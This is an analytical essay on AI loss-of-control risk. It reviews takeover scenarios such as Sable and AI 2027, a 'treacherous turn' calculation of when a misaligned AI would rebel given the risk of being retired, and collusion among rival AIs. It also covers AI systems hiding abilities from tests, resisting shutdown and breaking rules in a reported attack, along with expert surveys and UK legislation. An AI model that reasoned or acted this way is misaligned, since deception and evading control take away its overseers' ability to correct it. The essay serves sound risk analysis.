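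Patel's main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from failing school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. They are still much better at proving things than at asking new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company can use a method that works without knowing why. Researchers can also check many improvements automatically, for example by measuring how well a model predicts unseen text.

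Of the objections discussed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Cindy Wu's is the closest to METR's results. Wu argues that the hard part of research is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model cannot cheat on. Patel answers that good general measures already exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. But METR gave models almost exactly the job Wu describes when it asked them to design evaluations, and none of the results was useful. Until models can do that job, people have to supply the measures.

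Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software improvements on a fixed stock of chips can keep driving further improvements through many orders of magnitude. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the debate, Erdil himself says 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of this explosion above 50 per cent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

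If Kokotajlo or Patel is right, the takeoff could also be fast by Christiano's test, since world output has shown no sign of doubling in four years. If Erdil's median date is right, a utility that orders a transformer today will have it long before AI can do everyone's work. But a one-in-five chance that AI reaches that point much sooner is high for people who plan against rare failures. Erdil and Kokotajlo also agree that their estimates do not differ hugely.

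Some of the disagreement may shrink soon, because Erdil and Kokotajlo make different forecasts for the end of 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the same date.

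## Scenarios of sudden and gradual loss of control

Several researchers have written scenarios of how people might lose control to superintelligence, which even a correct forecast of when it will arrive would not explain. The loss takes days or weeks in some scenarios and many years in others, where people might not notice it until something breaks.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the one before. It can't show that the path is likely, and the details that make it vivid also make it less probable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI will take control of some country's electricity grid within 20 years. A writer turns this into a story in which the AI belongs to the grid operator (a 40 per cent chance, if a takeover happens at all), acts during a winter storm (25 per cent) and has help from another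 company's AI (20 per cent). If each percentage takes the earlier details as given, the story's probability is

0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or one in 500. The general claim still has a probability of one in ten, because many other stories would also make it true.

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people rated a hypothetical flood that drowned more than 1,000 people as more likely when it was caused by an earthquake in California than when it could happen anywhere in North America, from any cause.

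Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but Lifland thinks it is worth working out a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely. Carlsmith chose more general premises, which have a deadline of 2070 but name no company or weapon. Finding one detail of a scenario absurd therefore does not refute the general claim. An objection matters more if it applies to a step that many scenarios share.

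### Waiting for a decisive advantage

Most accounts of sudden loss of control share a threshold argument. Suppose an AI has a goal that people would stop it from pursuing. While they can stop it, it behaves well because rebelling would mean losing whatever it has. That reason disappears once it has a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that all its rivals together could not stop it. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn", which can happen without any change in the AI's goals.

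Steady growth in ability can then end in an abrupt break. In chess, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Suppose a contest between an AI and humanity followed the same formula, and the AI gained 400 points every year.

| Year | AI's rating compared with humanity's | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 1 | −400 | 9% |
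| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | +400 | 91% |
| 4 | +800 | 99% |

An AI that waited for a 95 per cent chance of success would behave well for three years and rebel early in the fourth. MIRI cites the board game Go as a real example of such a rapid reversal. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

However, waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers replace their models. At the end of year 1 it could rebel with a 9 per cent chance of winning, or wait a year for a 50 per cent chance. Waiting is better only if it has more than an 18 per cent chance of still being in use then. A model that expected its developer to retire it within months might act early and probably fail, which would warn people. It could be patient if it expected its successor to share its goals.

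The AI would also have to judge its chances well and keep to its plan across thousands of copies. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke the rules when they had little to gain, and wrote about it as they did so. This is evidence that some misaligned systems will reveal themselves early, though more capable ones may be more careful.

The threshold argument is also hard to test, because an AI that is waiting for its chance looks the same as a safe one. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu whose title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, fits this argument. But good behaviour can still be some evidence of safety. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and safe models always pass a test. If dangerous models pass it 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that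 the model is dangerous only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it to 9 per cent. In the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Patel identifies one crux as how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice. That depends largely on how often a dangerous system would seem nice too.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a sudden loss of control with a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though they do not expect events to follow it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model with a lasting memory. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words and becomes much more capable when it runs on many computers at once.

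In one scenario, the company Galvanic sets its AI, Sable, to work on a large collection of mathematics problems. Sable develops goals its makers never intended, escapes their control and later causes a pandemic. People turn to AI for treatments and to do the work of those who have died or fallen ill, so they supply the computers and robots that Sable needs. Once it can manage without people, it uses the planet for its own purposes and humanity dies out.

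At first, the infrastructure that matters is the computers Sable runs on. After the pandemic, it also includes whatever the survivors can no longer run themselves. A country without enough healthy engineers might willingly give an AI control of its power stations because they would otherwise shut down.

The story depends most on its beginning, in which a single training run produces a system that can outwit its makers before anyone has had the chance to study a weaker system with the same flaw. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how its team changed the story for a video. It notes that the book gives Sable several abilities that the most powerful models did not yet have but plausibly could within a few years. If those abilities arrived one at a time, in models from different companies, people would probably have to deal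 with less capable versions of Sable first.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, and people lose control in the one called "race".

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Training has left it with a drive to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is working against them, and someone leaks their memo about this to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep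 using Agent-4, because stopping could let China take the lead.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising senior officials. It could plausibly stage a coup but does not try, because people could probably still "pull the plug". This illustrates the threshold argument. Instead it makes itself indispensable, and by the end of 2028 factories it directs are building a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to let a joint successor replace them both. The successor serves the AIs' goals, though people take the agreement for a peace treaty. In 2030 it runs out of room for its factories, decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

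The AI kills people deliberately, but its motive is much like that of road builders clearing a site. People allow it to take control of infrastructure. OpenBrain's committee gives Agent-5 more freedom to work on power plants and data centres, governments waive regulations in special industrial zones, and officials who rely on the AI's advice later let it expand into the land where people live. Firewalls and one-way gateways would do little to stop this, because the people who control access grant it.

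In the story, people last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. In the meantime, the AIs cure most diseases and end poverty. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also distinguishes the point of no return from a visible takeover. A loss of control could therefore look sudden to the public even though it had become irreversible long before.

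The committee's vote matters most to the plot, because the happier ending branches off there. But the vote is fatal only because Agent-4 can give a more capable AI the goals it intends, which its makers could not do. The scenario makes this easier to believe by having 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 60 times human speed. If the work needed slow experiments or could not be hidden, people would have more chances to change their minds.

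In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises the scenario's final step. He thinks the biological attack is far from certain to work and asks what would happen if both sides had AI's powers. He argues that a world that has cured most diseases should also be better at stopping new ones. This objection is strong if people have defensive systems they can trust, but in the story they have none, because the AI that betrays them also runs the economy.

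### How the authors revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, never confidently predicted superintelligence in 2027. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the single most likely year and that the authors' medians were later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030.

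The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent, depending on the forecaster. They also expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 per cent.

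Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario. The scenario also has China bringing its AI research together under state direction in mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concludes that this had apparently not happened. The error matters because fear of China decides the committee's vote in the scenario, although competition between American companies could have a similar effect.

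A good record of predicting test results and revenue is a reason to take AI 2027's forecasts of AI progress seriously, but it provides no evidence about what goals a system like Agent-4 would have. AI 2027 describes its scenario after 2026 as much less well grounded.

### Slow erosion with a sudden end

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two problems that could build up as people use AI across society. He argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not begin with one system surprising its makers.

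One risk is that machine learning is better at pursuing goals people can easily measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes rather than actual crimes. Another is that training may produce systems that seek influence, since being useful and seeming harmless is a good way to get it. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. After that, they might gain more from the disorder than from continuing to behave well.

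A utility's managers might give an AI one grid task after another, judging it by cost and minutes of reported outage. The AI saves money by keeping less generation in reserve, which hardly affects reported outages in a normal year. Meanwhile, the operators who remember running the grid without AI retire. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano writes that such systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person, and that people may also automate the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

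Then a storm brings down several lines. The AI faces conditions unlike anything in its training and makes the shortage worse. Systems at neighbouring utilities fail in similar ways, and the outage spreads to the networks that repair crews need. So far this is a severe blackout, which people have recovered from before. For Christiano, the crucial difference from an ordinary accident is that capable, influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. The grid scenario is weakest on this point, because if engineers can shut the systems out and restart the grid by hand, the disaster doesn't lead to a permanent loss of control.

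Christiano also describes a loss of control without a disaster, in which leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. A minister might tell the utility to disconnect a data centre, and the automated system might ignore the instruction. In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that readers of such scenes could miss that by "influence" Christiano meant power in general, which could include robotic armies that people could not defeat.

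Christiano had made an exception in 2019, writing that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the standard picture. He now thinks a fast takeoff may be close. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, he described a severe risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Häggström summarises the path Christiano has in mind in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). In this scenario, a group of agents, like those in the Hugging Face attack but far more capable, takes over the company that built it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then seize the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government.

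Infrastructure comes into this scenario earlier and more directly than in the story of Sable or *AI 2027*. The agents would have to hold it against people who still controlled power stations and repair depots, unless they could win those people over or threaten them. The scenario depends most on this step, which would take more than a quick break-in.

### Loss of control without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose control without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part. If AI does the work, that need disappears. Companies replace staff to save money, then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits depends less on its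 citizens. AI also gives the state more influence over culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organise against the change. The paper concludes that making each AI do what its designers want would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

On this account, people could lose control of a grid without any machine disobeying an order, and perhaps without a blackout. The AI that runs the grid does exactly what the utility asks, but data centres outbid households for electricity, and their owners pay most of the country's taxes. The regulator, which relies on AI for advice, gives data centres priority in shortages. Voters object, but the government could lose most of its income if it offends the industry. After twenty years, a city may be unable to get enough power for its water pumps.

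States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of this account. Many are undemocratic, as it predicts, but Norway has remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that what a country does before the money arrives may matter a great deal.

*Why do we need social singularity?* examines both this account and Kasirzadeh's, and points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable, because people would have years to interrupt it and would start with votes, property and control of the police. Christiano answers that a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is easy to believe, since companies already have reasons to replace expensive labour, but it is harder to show that this pressure would defeat every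 attempt at resistance for decades.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the distinction between decisive and accumulative loss to catastrophes for all of humanity. People usually treat the harms that accumulate as ethical or social problems.

For a power grid, the accumulated harm could be a loss of resilience. Suppose a grid survives a severe shock if any one of four independent backups works, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. All four then fail in one shock out of 10,000. If retirements, spending cuts and reliance on one supplier gradually raise each backup's chance of failing to 50 per cent, all four fail in one shock out of 16. Each backup has become five times as likely to fail, but the failure of all four has become 625 times as likely. If a storm then caused a collapse, investigators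 might blame the storm and overlook the gradual weakening of the backups.

In the decisive version, an AI takes over a well-maintained grid at a time it chooses and disables all four backups together. Spare parts and trained crews are a good defence against the accumulative risk, but they help much less if the AI controls access to them. The two risks can also combine, because a hostile AI would need less ability to expect to win if the grid had been neglected.

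### Whether people would act on warning signs

OpenAI overlooked several warning signs before it linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, but then disclosed what had happened and reported that it had improved its monitoring. People can evidently miss a warning for weeks and still respond to it. Such a delay may be acceptable with current models, but it would be far too long if an AI needed only a few days to take control.

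In *AI 2027*, the public gets a much clearer warning. Newspapers report the memo, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The committee goes ahead because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. Later, people stop listening to warnings because they remember earlier predictions of disaster that did not come true.

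Christiano suggested in 2019 that if people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into tackling the cause. The signs of a gradual loss of control would be ambiguous anyway, since most people might be getting richer. He now adds that slowing down may put companies at a disadvantage even after a clear warning, because poor security would let others steal their models or methods.

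Governments sometimes act firmly on a warning from elsewhere. Germany shut down eight nuclear reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although none of its own had failed. But a nuclear accident is visible and frightening, and Germany was not in a race to build reactors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments cooperate and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this future as a recommendation, not a prediction.

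### Several competing AIs

If several companies and countries have powerful AI, a single system may be unable to take over because the others would stop or report it. Buterin's question about both sides having AI's powers suggests this, as does Tarsney's argument that seeking power is less attractive in a world of strong rivals.

Suppose five AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a takeover. If those chances are independent, all five would join in only one case out of 100,000. However, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Competition would therefore make a united takeover much rarer, but people would have to deal with more individual rebellions.

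The calculation changes if the AIs share a flaw. Companies use similar training methods and data, and they copy one another's successes. If there were a 5 per cent chance that a common method made all five AIs willing to join a takeover, the chance of a united takeover would be at least 5 per cent, however small the independent risk. The agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face attack is a mild warning of this risk, but most of them were copies of one model, so it is weak evidence of how rival AIs from different companies would behave.

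Rival AIs with different goals might also make a deal. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and bargains with it instead of warning people. In another comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who writes on AI risk, suggested that AIs might be able to merge, which would avoid the difficulties human organisations have in coordinating. A country seeking an economic advantage might then let one AI run its whole economy.

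A utility could use one AI to run its grid and a second to monitor the first. This would help most if different companies had built the two in different ways, and if the second could alert a person able to disconnect the first. Two copies of the same model would offer much less protection.

### The conquest of the Inca

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses the Spanish conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. On 16 November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 soldiers captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now Peru. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby and ruled perhaps 10 million people. He had received reports about the Spaniards but let them approach, apparently because he did not think so few men were dangerous.

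The episode shows that a small force can seize power from a large one without being stronger in every way. The Spaniards had horses, steel and surprise, and they knew that Hernán Cortés had captured the Aztec ruler in Mexico. Because the Inca state was highly centralised, capturing its ruler paralysed it. The Spaniards could then use the empire's roads and storehouses, much as an AI might take over a grid without damaging it.

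Yet the conquest took much longer than the capture. Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cusco in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572. The Spaniards also benefited from an epidemic, probably smallpox, that had apparently killed an earlier emperor, and from the civil war the Inca had just fought over who should succeed him. Thousands of people from groups the Inca had conquered, such as the Cañari, fought alongside the Spaniards. An AI could look for human allies too, but it could not count on an epidemic and a civil war to weaken its opponents first.

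The Pizarro example also leaves out expeditions that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of the expedition's members reached Mexico. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would have to include such failures.

The comparison fails in other ways, some of which favour people. People build AI systems, can test them before using them and supply their electricity, whereas the Inca had no such control over the Spaniards. But an AI with access to enough computers could copy itself, as Pizarro could not copy his soldiers, and would soon stop being a small force. The conquest is therefore good evidence against the claim that greater numbers always keep people safe, but it does not help estimate the probability of an AI takeover.

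### What people would see beforehand

The most useful difference between the accounts is in what they predict will happen before control is lost, because people could check those predictions while they still had time to act.

| Account | What people would see beforehand |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable | A large jump in one company's model, with little sign of danger; later a pandemic and rapidly growing dependence on AI |
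| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI doing most AI research; signs of deception and a public row; then a long boom in which AI seems safe |
| Christiano's 2026 scenario | Very rapid progress inside AI companies; agents breaking rules, as in July 2026 but with more ability; little time between the first serious incident and a takeover |
| Christiano's 2019 account | Better scores but worse results; operators who no longer understand their systems; occasional automated failures, then many at once during a crisis |
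| Kulveit and colleagues | Falling demand for human work; governments relying more on AI profits than on wages; laws that increasingly favour AI companies, with no rebellion |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Many separate harms, each apparently manageable; fewer working backups; slower recovery from each new shock |

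## What experts and legislators have concluded

Governments have to decide how to respond before anyone knows which of these accounts is most accurate. Many have consulted experts, whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a forecasting project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. In its main question about risk, respondents consider AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They assign probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five long-run effects that such AI might have on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

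| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median has not moved, but opinions vary widely around it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

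Small changes in wording had large effects. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, chosen at random, gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should not have been higher than the first. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an earthquake did in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment, though a preference for round numbers may explain part of the gap.

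Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If 40 per cent of respondents see at least a 10 per cent risk, but those who stayed silent are only half as likely to see one, the true share in 2023 was

0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 20 = 23 per cent.

The organisers paid participants and gave away little about the questions in the invitation, which should have reduced this problem without removing it.

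For a smaller survey from 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their concerns and their familiarity with the arguments behind them. Seventy-eight per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who learn them, or that worried people seek them out. In either case, a researcher's low estimate of the risk is often not a considered rejection of the theory.

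Not everyone who is concerned about superintelligent AI supports a ban. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70 per cent opposed pausing work on human-level AI until people could fully control it.

### Forecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to estimate the likelihood of several threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. However, superforecasters have a worse record than AI experts at predicting AI progress.

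The institute later asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss the question for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, hardly closer than when they began. Their median estimates for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become dangerous soon.

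### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, uses the strict definition of loss of control and gives no probability of it happening. It concluded in February that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities from their developers.

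It reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, others expect it, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The attack on Hugging Face five months later supports the finding about unsupervised work and does not contradict the judgement about current systems.

### Individual estimates

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
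| Yann LeCun | By 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021, revised 2022 | 5%, then above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10 to 20% | Human extinction within 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "High", with no figure | AI takeover within three years |

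These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. An AI could take over without killing everyone, so Christiano's warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, reported by Forbes Australia, is not a forecast of extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk, so his figure depends on what he expects from later models.

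Christiano showed in *My views on "doom"* (2023) how much an estimate of AI risk depends on the event being estimated. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same period. He warned that his numbers were unstable and that he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 per cent another.

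LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has two main reasons for his low estimate. He thinks language models will not lead to superintelligence, because language is only a small part of intelligence. He also argued with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligent machines need not have it. This answers people who imagine an AI with human instincts, but it does not rebut the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires no such urge.

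### How much weight the numbers can bear

An engineer can estimate the risk of a power transformer failing from the records of thousands of others, but no such records exist for superintelligent AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory on which to base an estimate, and that governments should not treat their guesses as measurements.

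The passing of time will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.01 per cent, and you think each equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the second forecaster's chance of having been right rises only to

0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9) = 53 per cent.

If the decade ends in extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

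Selection bias affects individual estimates even more than surveys. Someone who thinks advanced AI is harmless is unlikely to spend a career making it safe, so a safety team will contain many worried people whatever the evidence. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy are also unlikely to study its risks in detail.

The participants in this debate have different financial interests. Hubinger's employer sells AI, and talk of its dangers can make a product seem powerful or encourage rules that burden smaller rivals, but it can also frighten customers and invite a ban. LeCun co-founded a company developing an alternative to language models, so he stands to gain if investors believe language models are a dead end. Campaign groups raise money by warning of disaster. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere or wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to their arguments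 than to their figures.

The estimates show that many people who know the technology well, including some who build it, do not regard the risk as negligible. They cannot establish whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. They also provide little evidence about infrastructure, because someone who knows how to train models does not necessarily know how to restart a power grid.

### The argument in the House of Lords

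The British Parliament has debated superintelligence several times since the start of 2026. On 8 January, a speaker in the Lords asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium.

Hunt warned that states could lose control of their critical infrastructure. In the transcript of that debate in Parallel Parliament (2026), he gives this warning while discussing military powers that adopt AI to gain an advantage over one another, not an AI that clears people away like ants. He argued that no state, including the United States and China, would want to lose control, so all of them had a reason to negotiate.

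The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger came much closer to the full argument. He described a superintelligence with superhuman hacking skills seizing computer networks, financial systems, power grids and communications, after which people would find it extremely hard to regain control. He said it might sideline or eliminate people if it decided that they were "an obstacle", and he gave an intelligence explosion and power-seeking as routes to this. His speech touched on all five premises, but in four minutes he could offer little evidence that a superintelligence that broke into a grid could keep control of it, which is the step where the record of past failures gives people most hope.

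Strasburger also cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. If he meant the AI Impacts survey, this is true of only one version of the question. That version asked about a fifth of the respondents about people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. On the main question, 48 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more.

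Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbencher, replied that experts disagreed about how soon superintelligence might arrive. After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, he had concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to give AISI legal powers to test models. At the time, AISI could test them only with companies' agreement.

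The Conservative Lord Markham thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities, and he thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources and be easier to hide. A one-sided moratorium, he argued, might therefore let a hostile state or a terrorist group build it first. Today's most advanced models, however, need huge numbers of chips in large data centres, which are difficult to conceal. Markham's objection will become stronger if better software reduces the number of chips required. It also depends on whoever builds a superintelligence first being able to control it, which supporters of a moratorium deny.

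Supporters cited past treaties. Hunt mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention and a nuclear agreement of the 1980s. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, within two years, though universal ratification took until 2009. The treaty is still a good example of rivals cooperating during the Cold War, but industry was already developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas no company has a substitute for superintelligence that would bring the same power without the risk.

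The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not offer a moratorium. She said that existing regulators would continue to supervise most AI where people use it, and that AISI had tested more than 30 models. Clement-Jones had already objected that regulating use comes too late if a system is more capable than its regulator.

The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Lord Leong told the Lords on 3 February that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

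### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made the argument in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament (2026) lists his proposal as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told MPs a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and could seize control of critical infrastructure.

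The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Hunt and another peer had also thanked ControlAI for its support in the January debate. The speeches and the Bill are partly the work of one campaign, so they are not independent confirmations of the danger.

An earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police). The definition that Pinsent Masons quoted when Sobel introduced the Bill is essentially the same. Parliament usually prints the full text of such a bill only shortly before its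 second reading, so the provisions described below are those of the draft and may have changed.

Because a ban on finished superintelligences might come too late, the draft also covers what it calls precursors. Four of these are skills that an AI can exercise without meaningful human direction:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff;
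- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

The draft also treats computing power as a resource to monitor and bans automated AI research unless people set or approve the aims and methods at each important stage.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligence, or intentionally carries out the banned kind of automated research, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, a court would have to order the forfeiture of the model and related equipment, and normally their destruction. The penalty for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection about ministerial reviews instead of the one that creates the offence, an error Parliament could easily correct.

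The draft Bill's section on infrastructure would require ministers to plan how to keep essential services running if someone built a superintelligence anywhere in the world, and to rehearse the plans every six months. This would be useful even to people who reject the rest of the Bill and prefer resilience to a ban.

### What the definition assumes

The definition does not mention intelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal from Sobel, also defined superintelligence by what it could do to national security and human oversight. This approach avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence but changes what the word covers. It would include a program that was good only at hacking if that program could disable the police and the army, and it might exclude an AI that surpassed every human scientist if the authorities could easily switch it off.

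The Bill's definition also does not require misalignment. An AI that obeyed a company's orders perfectly would be illegal if it could overpower the state. The Bill therefore does not depend on the disputed theories about what goals an AI would have, and it fits Nielsen's view that the danger comes from the power itself.

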